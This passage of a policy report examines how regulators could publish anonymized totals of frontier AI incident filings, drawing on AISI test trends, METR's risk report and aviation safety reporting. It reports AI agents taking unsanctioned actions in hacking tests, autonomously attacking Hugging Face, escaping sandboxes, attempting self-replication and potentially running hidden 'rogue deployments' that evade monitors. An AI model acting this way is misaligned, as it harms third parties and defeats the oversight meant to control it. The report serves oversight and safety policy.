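A total also has to be compared with how much AI agents are used. Suppose that reported incidents double from 4 to 8 while the time that agents spend working rises from 10 million hours to 40 million. The total shows that the public faces twice as many incidents, but it doesn't show that agents have become safer per hour of use, with the rate falling from 0.4 incidents per million hours to 0.2.

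Of the cases Lemieux and Abouzeid collected, only the UK institute's test came with a denominator. The institute ran 122 hacking tests in July 2026 with internet access deliberately switched on, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about 8%. The institute also gave the number of runs for each model, so readers can compare the models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 in 35 runs, and the remaining 44 runs had none. A regulator that received only the total of 19 actions couldn't have calculated the 8% rate or compared the models.

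The institute's rate applies only to its own conditions, though. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and warned that the public doesn't get the models in that form. Multiplying 8% by the number of tasks people give to Claude or ChatGPT would produce a frightening but meaningless figure.

California requires no comparable data from developers. At least four denominators would be useful.

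| Denominator | What it would help to show | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of frontier developers | Whether a rise comes from more companies filing | Nobody has a complete public list |
| Hours of agent use, inside and outside the company | Whether use is becoming safer | Each developer |
| Training and test runs with tools or network access | How often models break out before release | Each developer |
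| Share of model activity that the company monitors | Whether a rise comes from better detection | Each developer |

The last of these, the share of activity monitored, may be the most important, though it isn't a measure of exposure in the usual sense. If a company reported that it had monitored 20% of its agents' activity one year and 90% the next, an assessor would expect its incident count to rise sharply and wouldn't be alarmed when it did.

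One of the November recommendations would help a little. It would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. That figure could serve as a rough measure of one kind of internal use, and it might rise with the number of agents working unsupervised inside the company. It wouldn't cover customers' use, or tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

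### Counts from the news, and the FDA's warnings

International assessors can already use larger counts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that editors build mainly from news coverage, lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news articles about AI incidents and hazards.

The database's total rose by 55%, and with numbers this large, a jump of that size would practically never happen by chance if the underlying rate had stayed the same. But an event is counted only if a journalist learns about it and finds it interesting, and an editor adds it to the database. More people also used AI in 2025 than in 2024, and newspapers paid more attention to it, so the rise doesn't show that a given AI system became more dangerous.

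Media counts and regulators' counts also cover different incidents. The AI Incident Database includes deepfake scams, faulty facial recognition and self-driving car crashes, most of which have nothing to do with frontier developers. It can also include the Hugging Face attack because newspapers covered it, while California's total leaves the attack out. A database built from the news will never include an escape that a company caught and kept quiet, but a regulator's total would include it if the law required companies to report it. Counting such escapes is the main reason to want an official figure, and it depends almost entirely on the wider definition.

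Medicine has decades of experience with similar reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects from drug companies, doctors and patients, but warns against using them to calculate how often a side effect occurs. Many side effects go unreported, some cases are reported more than once, and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug. News coverage can lead to more reports about a drug even when it is no more dangerous than before.

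All of these warnings apply to California's total. A widely covered attack might lead the public to send Cal OES several accounts of the same event, along with reports of chatbots behaving oddly. It can also be unclear whether a model caused the harm, since a person may have directed it.

The FDA can use prescription and sales data, which come from outside the reporting system, to estimate how many people took a drug, while the equivalent data on AI agents are held by the companies that file the reports. The FDA also has millions of reports, so its analysts can check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug compared with other drugs. That comparison doesn't require knowing how many people took each drug, but it doesn't work with only two or sixteen reports.

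The FDA uses its reports mainly to decide what to investigate, and Cal OES could do the same with far fewer. Its staff can read every report in full and ask each company what its monitors missed. They could then describe the kinds of failure they found in the annual report, which would be more useful to assessors than knowing whether the total went from 3 to 7.

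## What pooled risk assessments can say

A regulator can count incidents once it has decided what one incident is. It can't total the other confidential filings, summaries of internal-use risk assessments, in the same way, because each contains a company's judgment about harm that hasn't happened. If five companies each rate the risk from their own models as low, "five of five rated the risk low" is true, but readers learn little from it unless they know what each company meant by "low". California's annual report won't cover these assessments, but New York's and Illinois's could, so a regulator may face this problem by January 2028.

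### What a summary is likely to contain

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies which facts about internal models companies should disclose. The best guide to what the filings are likely to contain is therefore what companies already publish and what outside researchers have asked them to file.

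Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose a format meant to suit California, New York and the EU at once, drawing on risk reports that Anthropic and others have published. It covers two dangers: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an employee who abuses access to one. For each, the company would address three things:

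- **Means:** whether the model or employee is capable of causing the harm, using evidence such as test scores and the share of the company's engineering tasks that the model can do.
- **Motive:** whether they are inclined to cause it. For models, the evidence includes "honeypot" tests, in which researchers give a model an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave.
- **Opportunity:** whether permissions, monitoring and other controls would let them do it undetected.

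The company would then argue that its internal use adds little risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public.

Two companies can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. One might argue that its model is too weak to do serious harm, and the other that its model is strong but closely watched. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a model's weakness to lose force soonest, because models keep improving. A figure that recorded only the conclusions would not show how many companies were relying on an argument that might fail within a year.

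The summaries may also cover different dates, since companies needn't file on the same schedule. For example, Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. A summary from early February would have described a much weaker set of models than one from March.

### Why one company's "low" is not another's

California leaves companies to design their own risk management, so each writes its own thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording from three companies' frameworks. The table paraphrases the thresholds for hacking and the lower of the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

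| Company | Hacking | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None. Its framework left the threshold undecided, then dropped the category in February 2026 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
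| OpenAI (its "High" level) | The model removes existing bottlenecks to attacking on a larger scale | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021 |

Two models from April 2026 show how this affects a pooled count. Testers gave both a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for hacking and added safeguards. Anthropic had never set a hacking threshold, so Mythos Preview did not cross one. A regulator counting the companies that reported reaching a hacking threshold would have recorded OpenAI and missed Anthropic, whose model completed the attack more often.

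According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic decided against general release because of the model's hacking abilities. The count would not have reflected the stronger model or the stricter response.

Using the same labels does little to make developers' risk ratings comparable. OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking describes what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Another developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves "critical" for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios. That rating depends on competitors' models. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model, neither uniquely enables the scenario, and the rating could fall although the model hasn't changed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026)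 warns that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually normalize intolerable risks. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools of 2021, a fixed baseline.

The companies' wording is most similar for biological weapons, but their ratings still reflect different degrees of caution. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High but said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. Anthropic declared its own threshold provisionally crossed with Claude Opus 4, also as a precaution. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. Gemini may in fact have been below it, or Google DeepMind may have wanted stronger evidence before declaring a threshold crossed. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes that model's tests, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes.

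Numbers would make "low" easier to interpret, but Bengio and colleagues note that frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no quantitative risk thresholds. Suppose "low" means a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If five companies each run that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. If "low" means one in ten thousand, the chance is about 0.05%. The published total, "five of five rated the risk low," would be the same in both cases.

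A rating can also rest on a weak argument. In February 2026, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development to be very low. METR, which had access to non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support this judgment. That doesn't make the risk high, but a tally of ratings would count a poorly supported "very low" the same as a well-supported one.

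### Four summaries that would still work

A regulator can avoid most of these problems by pooling facts, or by pooling judgments that companies express in the same units. Either approach requires some standardization first.

Pooled risk assessments can report how many companies have reached a threshold, provided that the companies share one and a test can show whether a model has reached it. For hacking, Anterola and colleagues propose that a model reaches the threshold if it completes the 32-step attack at least once within a limit of 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that models process. Both April models would have reached it. Companies could keep stricter thresholds of their own. The count would show how widely a dangerous ability had spread, which matters because one company's precautions achieve less if its competitors take none. But the count would stop being informative once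 every company had reached the threshold, so the regulator would need a harder test ready. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to set a threshold.

They also try to convert hacking thresholds into money. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm each success does, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. Another factor adjusts for who can use the model. This puts the companies' results in a common unit, but a regulator still shouldn't add them up, because the same criminals could use any of several models.

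The inputs are also uncertain. The estimated global cost of cybercrime, $500 billion a year, has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other values are the authors' assumptions. The method covers only people who misuse a model, so it would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face on their own.

**Medians and ranges** work for quantities such as the share of changes to a company's training process that a human expert reviews, or how long its agents typically run without human direction. Charnock and colleagues say companies should disclose both. The regulator would have to set the unit, the period and the definition of an internal model. Some researchers count only models that nobody outside the company can use, whereas Charnock and colleagues also include publicly available models used for sensitive work inside it. Under the narrower definition,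 a company that released its best model would appear to have stopped using it internally.

The median would show typical practice, and the bottom of the range would show how far behind the weakest company was. For safeguards, the weakest company probably matters more than the typical one. The median is also a poor summary of probabilities. In the example above, the median company has a 1% risk, but the public faces a risk of nearly 5%. If the companies' failures had a common cause, such as a flaw in a monitoring method they all used, the public's risk would be closer to 1%. A regulator can't choose between these figures without knowing how the companies' risks are related.

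**Pooled assessments can show how often companies name a risk or a safeguard.** Counting these mentions requires a checklist with definitions, because a company that doesn't mention a safeguard may still have it. For the same reason, Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies explain any evidence they leave out. Anterola and colleagues cite a similar tally that METR made from twelve published safety policies. All twelve included accountability mechanisms, nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

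Such figures would show which safeguards had become standard and which ones companies tended to skip, but not whether the safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A checklist would have recorded that Anthropic had monitoring, but not that the monitoring had these vulnerabilities.

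Differences between companies' scales matter much less if each company keeps its own scale fixed and reports only change. The regulator would ask each company whether a given risk had risen, fallen or stayed the same since its last filing, then publish how many companies gave each answer. Companies would have to flag changes to their own definitions. Otherwise, Anthropic's removal of its hacking category in February 2026 might look like a reduction in risk.

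Publishing how many companies improved or got worse can reveal changes that a median hides. Suppose that five companies monitor 20%, 30%, 60%, 90% and 95% of their agents' activity, and a year later the figures, in the same order, are 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 95%. The median is 60% in both years, but two companies have improved by at least 25 percentage points and one has got worse by 25, which an assessor would want to know. However, "two up, one down, two unchanged" doesn't show whether any company's monitoring was adequate, so it would be best to publish the range too, if the small number of companies allows that.

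### One public body, the same tests

A government can avoid the problem of inconsistent ratings by doing the measuring itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, and until late 2025 it mostly shared the results within government and with AI companies. On December 18, 2025, it published trends from tests of more than 30 models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

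| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 11 self-replication tests, best models | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Score on open-ended biology questions, relative to PhD-level experts | About 40% below (2022) | About 60% above (2025) |
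| Expert time needed to break a leading system's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a system released six months later |

Self-replication means a model copies itself onto other computers without anyone explicitly telling it to. AISI's tests cover the skills this would take, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power. Two models scored above 60% on a subset of 11 tests from a suite of 20.

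This doesn't mean that a model has a 60% chance of copying itself across the internet. The tests are simplified, and a real attempt would require several steps in a row: getting the model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying itself there and staying there. Even if a model had an independent 60% chance at each step, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6^4). Leading models were also weaker at the last two steps than at obtaining money and computing power.

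The trends are comparable because AISI gave the models the same tasks, usually ten times each, and scored them in the same way. In one experiment, AISI improved the tools and instructions around a single leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. If companies tested their own models with their own tools, a gap of that size between two companies might reflect only the difference in tools. AISI's conditions still varied somewhat, because it tested later versions of some older models, and some models had different safeguards from the public versions.

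AISI didn't name any models or companies, explaining that it wanted to show trends rather than compare developers. It called the two systems in the safeguards test Model A and Model B. The anonymity was fairly weak, because AISI plotted models by release date, which is usually public. AISI also didn't anonymize models in all its work. In 2026 it published an evaluation of GPT-5.5's hacking skills, and it estimated that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed leading closed models by four to seven months.

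Many of the charts show the best result so far at each date. That suits dangerous abilities, since one capable model is enough to cause harm, but it would be misleading for safeguards, since attackers can pick the weakest system. For safeguards, AISI therefore showed pairs of systems instead of a single trend line. It found a way to break the safeguards of every system it tested, and some recent ones could be broken with basic, widely available methods.

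Trends this fast also go out of date quickly. In December, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In 2026 it reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. A regulator that published once a year could easily report an outdated pace.

AISI's figures can't replace the confidential filings, because tests of a model don't show how a company uses it. They don't cover how many agents a company runs internally, what permissions those agents have, how much of their activity is monitored, or what has already gone wrong. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of most outside testing, in which testers access models through external interfaces and see little of the company's own systems.

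### An evaluator that pooled companies' private evidence

METR has come closest to combining the two approaches. It announced in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry. It published the first, the *Frontier Risk Report*, in May 2026 and named the four companies that took part, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how it used those models. According to METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026), METR also prepared private reports on the individual companies.

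METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the method. METR asked three questions, which closely match the means, motive and opportunity in Delaney and colleagues' format:

- **What could the companies' internal agents do?** METR used six sets of standard tests, eight open-ended challenges, and information from the companies about their use of agents.
- **Would the agents attempt harmful actions?** METR gathered incidents from published documents, private reports by companies and cheating in its own tests. It placed them all on the same two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and the other for how much it did to avoid detection.
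- **Would the companies' safeguards stop them?** METR examined how the companies monitored their agents and whether a model could hide its reasoning.

METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents couldn't hide a large one from an active company investigation, or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

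METR applied its own standard to evidence from all four companies instead of averaging their ratings, so the differences between their thresholds and rating words hardly mattered. The incident scales would be the easiest part for a regulator to copy, since officials could place any company's report on them. But without a denominator, officials still couldn't show how often agents misbehave.

This approach has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check a judgment that depends on private evidence, so they have to trust METR. The main finding is also ambiguous, because it could apply to all four companies or to only some of them. In one case, METR gave up anonymity to provide more detail, naming Anthropic as the company where its researcher had disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. It added that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes.

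More evidence of this kind may come from outside evaluators. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that such evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and state whether any redactions affect their conclusions. But each report would cover a single, named company, and combining them would require the evaluators to use the same standard for every company.

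New York's new office will have broader coverage than METR, because every large frontier developer must file with it, but the filings will contain much less detail. Its staff could grade all the summaries against one standard, as METR did, if the summaries contained the facts the standard required. Delaney and colleagues encourage regulators to issue a standard template for this purpose, and New York's rulemaking power probably allows this.

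## The case for leaving firms unnamed, and the case against

METR could name Anthropic when an example needed more detail. Cal OES won't have that choice, because California's law requires anonymity in the annual report. The argument for this rule has three premises:

1. Companies that expect the state to name them will report less, or more vaguely.
2. Naming a company would expose trade secrets, security weaknesses or information that bears on national security.
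3. The public can get what it needs from the filings without names.

The case for leaving firms unnamed depends mostly on the premise that they will report more candidly if they aren't named. Cal OES can cut a trade secret from a report and still name the company, but it can't publish an incident that the company never mentioned.

### Why a company might hold back

Researchers made the candor argument about AI before any state required reports. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors included two OpenAI employees, called incident sharing a collective action problem. A developer that publishes its failures damages its reputation and can't trust competitors to publish theirs, so developers keep quiet. The paper suggested that, until governments required sharing, developers could report anonymously to a trusted third party, which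 would remove identifying details before passing anything on.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, add legal liability to the reasons a company might stay silent. Under their proposal, government agencies with good enough security learn which company filed a report, while competing developers and outside experts see a version without the name. They concede that readers may sometimes infer the company from the tests it ran.

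These proposals support California's rule less than they seem to, because both use anonymity to encourage reports from companies that don't have to file them. Avin and colleagues offered it as a stopgap. Kolt and colleagues list it under voluntary reporting, and for a mandatory system they recommend legal safe harbors, better-funded agencies and penalties for misreporting. Both groups also argue from incentives, without data on how much AI developers withhold. Aviation, which has run confidential reporting for 50 years, is a better source of evidence.

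### How NASA hides the people who report

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and everyone aboard died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

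The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a voluntary reporting program and asked NASA, which doesn't police pilots, to run it. FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explains that having NASA handle the raw reports would keep reporters anonymous and bring in more information. The program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976.

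NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains how NASA removes identities from reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter for clarification. NASA then returns the top strip of the form, with the reporter's name and address, as proof of submission and destroys the original. According to the FAA, it may not ask NASA for anything that might reveal who was involved, and NASA may not release such information.

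Part of what remains goes into a public database. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a set of drone incidents, includes a record from a search-and-rescue pilot who flew a demonstration at a conference and realized afterwards that the team's permit covered only its home county. The record gives the month, a six-hour window, and the drone's model and altitude, but calls the airport "ZZZ". A reader can still learn what went wrong and how to avoid it.

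NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. That growth is consistent with the idea that secrecy encourages candor, but doesn't prove it. Air travel also grew, reporting moved online, and secrecy wasn't the only incentive to report. The FAA waives fines and license suspensions for people who broke a rule inadvertently and reported it to NASA within 10 days, if the FAA hasn't found them in violation in the previous five years. The totals don't show how many pilots would have reported with the immunity but without the secrecy.

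NASA treats a count of the aviation safety reports it receives as a minimum, and sees the real value of the system in the reporters' own accounts. It receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, and says these could be more than half of all such cases or a small fraction. One area can look more dangerous than another just because its pilots know the program better. The FAA also advises against using the reports to determine trends.

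### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

ASRS protects people who report hazards, and they often aren't responsible for those hazards. In 2023 NASA issued a notice about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport, and the airport agreed to repaint them. NASA could name the airport because doing so didn't identify the reporter. Under California's law, the company that reports an incident is usually the company whose model caused it, so hiding the reporter also hides who was responsible. The closest equivalent of a pilot who reports to ASRS is an employee of an AI company, whom the whistleblower provisions protect separately.

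Aviation also keeps accidents out of the confidential system. The FAA's *Business Rules* explains that NASA forwards reports about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and reports about crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department. The NTSB investigates the accidents and publishes its findings, including the operators' names. Three of the four categories in California's definition of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so they resemble accidents much more than near misses. The aviation precedent supports naming the company in those cases, and it supports anonymity for deception that harmed nobody and for the sandbox escapes that California may add to its definition.

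A second aviation program is closer to the AI case because companies supply its data. The FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007 to pool airlines' flight recordings and internal safety reports. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, holds the data and calculates all the pooled results, according to the *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013). The FAA sees only combined figures that nobody can attribute to a single operator, according to the business aviation association NBAA.

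Airlines can compare their own record with an industry norm, but not with a named rival's. According to ASIAS, in 2014 an industry safety team adopted its first safety measures based entirely on such data, without waiting for an accident. The program has grown from seven airlines to more than 220 operators.

ASIAS is good evidence that competitors will share sensitive data if a trusted outsider keeps their names from the regulator and the regulator promises not to punish them. California offers AI developers neither condition. Cal OES knows which company filed each report and may pass reports to other state agencies. ASIAS also shares its results mainly with its participants, so its success is weak evidence that companies would accept published totals. It is also much harder to identify one operator in a pool of 220 than one company in a pool of six.

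### Candor when the law requires reports

Keeping firms unnamed may seem to bring California no benefit, because the state requires developers to report whether or not the public will learn their names.

However, the law can only compel a company to report what it has found. The company decides how hard to look, first judges whether an event meets the definition, and writes the description. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A company could also technically comply by filing a "short, plain statement" that leaves out what an investigator would want to know.

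The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for a large developer. If the state has a 10% chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected fine is at most $100,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in less than two hours. If publicity would lose the company one large customer, staying silent looks cheaper. A company that hides an incident also risks a scandal, lawsuits and an employee who talks to the Attorney General, and these probably matter more than the fine. California could keep firms anonymous so that they lose less by reporting, and also raise the fine for hiding incidents.

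But leaving a company's name out of the annual report protects it only from bad publicity and from people who would learn of the incident by reading the report, not from the state. By contrast, when a pilot reports a mistake to NASA, NASA keeps the pilot's identity from the regulator, and the pilot gets a waiver of the penalty. If developers mainly fear liability, the safe harbor that Kolt and colleagues propose for liability arising from reporting would encourage candor more than anonymity would.

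### The developers that named themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts in 2026 even though California's law didn't require any of them to report, which seems to contradict the candor premise.

OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face wasn't entirely voluntary. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, and its investigators or the police might have traced the attack. But OpenAI also disclosed more than it had to. Its staff told a security conference in Las Vegas that the models had worked together through message boards, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. It then asked California for stricter rules, although it had lobbied against the law a year earlier.

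A company can also gain from openness. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules OpenAI wanted could burden smaller competitors and protect OpenAI's lead. He added that they might be necessary anyway.

Anthropic and Meta followed OpenAI within days, which fits the collective action problem that Avin and colleagues describe. Once one large developer has admitted a failure, the next one loses less by doing the same. Named disclosure can therefore spread without a regulator or a trusted third party.

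Still, these three cases don't show how companies would behave in general, because nobody can count the developers that found a breakout and said nothing. The next developer that discovers an escape nobody else has noticed will know that California's attorney general sued OpenAI, and its lawyers may well advise it to describe the event as briefly as possible. The candor premise is most plausible for these private near misses, because outsiders are unlikely to find out about them, and weakest for attacks that have a victim.

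### Harmful facts and embarrassing ones

The risk to trade secrets and security usually comes from the details in a filing, although the argument for anonymity on these grounds treats the company's name as the danger. Kolt and colleagues would protect trade secrets by having an incident report describe what the model did but omit its architecture, training methods, computing power and data. California's law already excludes trade secrets, whether or not Cal OES names the company.

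It helps to ask what somebody could do with each fact.

| Fact in a filing | Who could use it | Would removing the name help? | Does the danger pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrepaired flaw in a company's sandbox | Attackers | Only a little, since they could try every developer | Yes, after the repair |
| What an unreleased model can do | Competitors | Yes | Mostly, after release |
| The exact method a model used to break into another company | Criminals who want to copy it | No | Only when potential victims have fixed the weakness |
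| The company monitors 20% of its agents' activity | A dishonest employee, or an attacker | Yes | Yes, if monitoring improves |
| The company had three incidents last year | Nobody, though customers may think less of it | Yes | It was never dangerous |

A named annual total would reveal a company's incident count, the only information in its filings that is merely embarrassing. A regulator shouldn't accept a security argument for hiding that count unless the company can explain how somebody would use it to cause harm.

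If a foreign government has stolen a model's weights and investigators are quietly tracing the theft, publishing even a count of one next to the company's name could warn the thieves that the theft has been discovered. That is a good reason to delay naming the company until the investigation is over, but it doesn't apply to most incidents.

Publishing that "one developer's test environment had an open internet connection" warns the whole industry, but adding the developer's name would also show attackers where to look. The security premise therefore supports publishing counts by firm, or causes without firms' names, but not linking a firm to a cause until the flaw is fixed.

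### Who can do without names

Whether published totals can serve the public without naming firms depends on what they are for. Kolt and colleagues list three goals for reporting: making people aware of risks, pushing developers toward safer practices, and giving regulators enough information to act. Regulators already have the names, and a scientist studying how models escape rarely needs them.

Leaving firms unnamed makes it harder to push developers toward safer practices, because that relies partly on outside scrutiny. Avin and colleagues want people to be able to judge which developers deserve trust, so that users, employees and investors can choose between them. Anonymized totals don't show customers which companies are safer. Bommasani and colleagues expect greater transparency to advance accountability, competition and public trust.

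Pooling can even make careful companies look worse. Suppose five companies report ten incidents, nine of them from one company. The average is two, so the four companies that had one incident between them look as bad as the fifth, and the fifth looks much safer than it is.

The best reply is that publishing each company's count could be just as unfair, because better monitoring raises the count. If newspapers ranked developers by reported incidents, the easiest way for a company to improve its rank would be to stop looking for incidents. Until regulators also collect data on monitoring, a ranking that names companies would probably do more harm than good.

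For the public, though, it matters most that somebody who can fix a problem hears about it. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a review for the NTSB, found evidence of the risk in safety data from before the crash. People had filed more than 18 reports a year of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. Position data showed 65.6 encounters a month within 1,000 feet and 5.6 within 500 feet.

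That is roughly one report for every four encounters within 500 feet, or one for every 44 within 1,000 feet. The comparison is rough because nobody had agreed on what counted as a close encounter, and the pooled airline program's first estimates conflicted with later ones. But it shows how much can go unreported even in a mature reporting culture. The Army's reporting system had no record of any near misses around the airport.

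Anonymity didn't cause this failure. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year's* (2026) reports that the NTSB blamed the FAA's handling of the helicopter route, among other things, and found that limited access to and use of the data had kept government and industry from identifying the hazard. Confidential channels also hadn't removed people's fear of speaking up. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told the Senate that many people were afraid to talk to her investigators.

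The problem was concentrated at one airport, and a national total would have hidden it. Likewise, a total for all frontier developers could stay flat while one company's controls failed. Cal OES would know which company and could alert other state officials, but foreign governments whose citizens use that company's models would see only the flat total.

### Delay, consent and causes

Regulators could name companies after a delay, as a compromise between naming all of them and naming none. Avin and colleagues describe this practice in cybersecurity, where researchers report a flaw privately and the company has time to fix it before the public finds out. A regulator could name a company once it had fixed the flaw, or after 12 months at the latest, so that no company could avoid being named by postponing the fix.

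A delay would solve most of the security problem but much less of the candor problem, since the company would know from the start that its name would eventually be published. It would also differ from the aviation model, because NASA destroys its originals and couldn't name a reporter later. California's law sets no end date for anonymity, so the Legislature would probably have to amend it first.

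Naming a company with its consent is easier. Companies can already name themselves, and Cal OES could confirm that a company's public account matches its confidential filing. But companies would probably consent more readily to being named for incidents they had handled well, and readers would draw conclusions about the rest. If the state reports two incidents among five known filers, and four of them announce that neither was theirs, the fifth is identified without its consent. Careful companies have good reason to announce this, because the anonymous total casts suspicion on them.

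The most promising option is to publish causes without names, as NASA does. For example, after reading one sentence about the testing partner's mistake behind Anthropic's four incidents, other developers could check their own tests without knowing whose had failed or how many times.

Such warnings needn't wait for an annual report. NASA issued 36 safety alerts in February 2026, sending each to an organization that could look into the problem. Cal OES could send developers a detailed warning, then publish a shorter one after they had fixed the flaw. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own, and California already requires its frontier developers to file theirs.

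This option doesn't let outsiders compare companies, and it requires staff who understand the incidents well enough to explain them. It also works better when the stated cause is more specific, but specific details can identify a company because people in a small industry often know which company uses which testing partner.

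## How a published total can identify a firm

A regulator can remove every revealing detail from its annual report and still expose a company, because readers can combine the published numbers with what they already know. Statisticians plan for this by imagining an intruder, whom Skinner describes in *Statistical Disclosure Control For Survey Data* as a hypothetical person who tries to learn something about a survey respondent from the published results. For an AI regulator's figures, the most likely intruders are rival developers, journalists and investors.

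Identity disclosure, the statisticians' term for re-identification, means working out which firm a published figure or description concerns. Attribute disclosure means learning a new fact about a firm, and it can happen without identity disclosure. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (2021) counts it whenever a publication reveals something previously unknown about an organization, even if nobody formally re-identifies the organization. For example, "every developer reported an incident" reveals that fact about each developer.

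Inferential disclosure means that the published data let someone estimate a fact about a firm more accurately than they otherwise could. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *What types of disclosures can take place and be managed*, disclosure control isn't intended to prevent it. That makes sense for household surveys, because any good study of wages helps people guess what a nurse earns, but less sense for six competing companies, where an estimate that is off by one incident is nearly as useful as the true number.

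US statistical agencies must protect businesses as well as people. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22* describes their aim as making the risk of disclosure very small, which is more realistic than eliminating it.

### Six invented developers

Suppose a state has widened its definition of a critical safety incident to include sandbox escapes, and six developers, A to F, report 25 incidents in a year. Each incident has one type.

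| | A | B | C | D | E | F | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Deception | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Weight theft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Physical harm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
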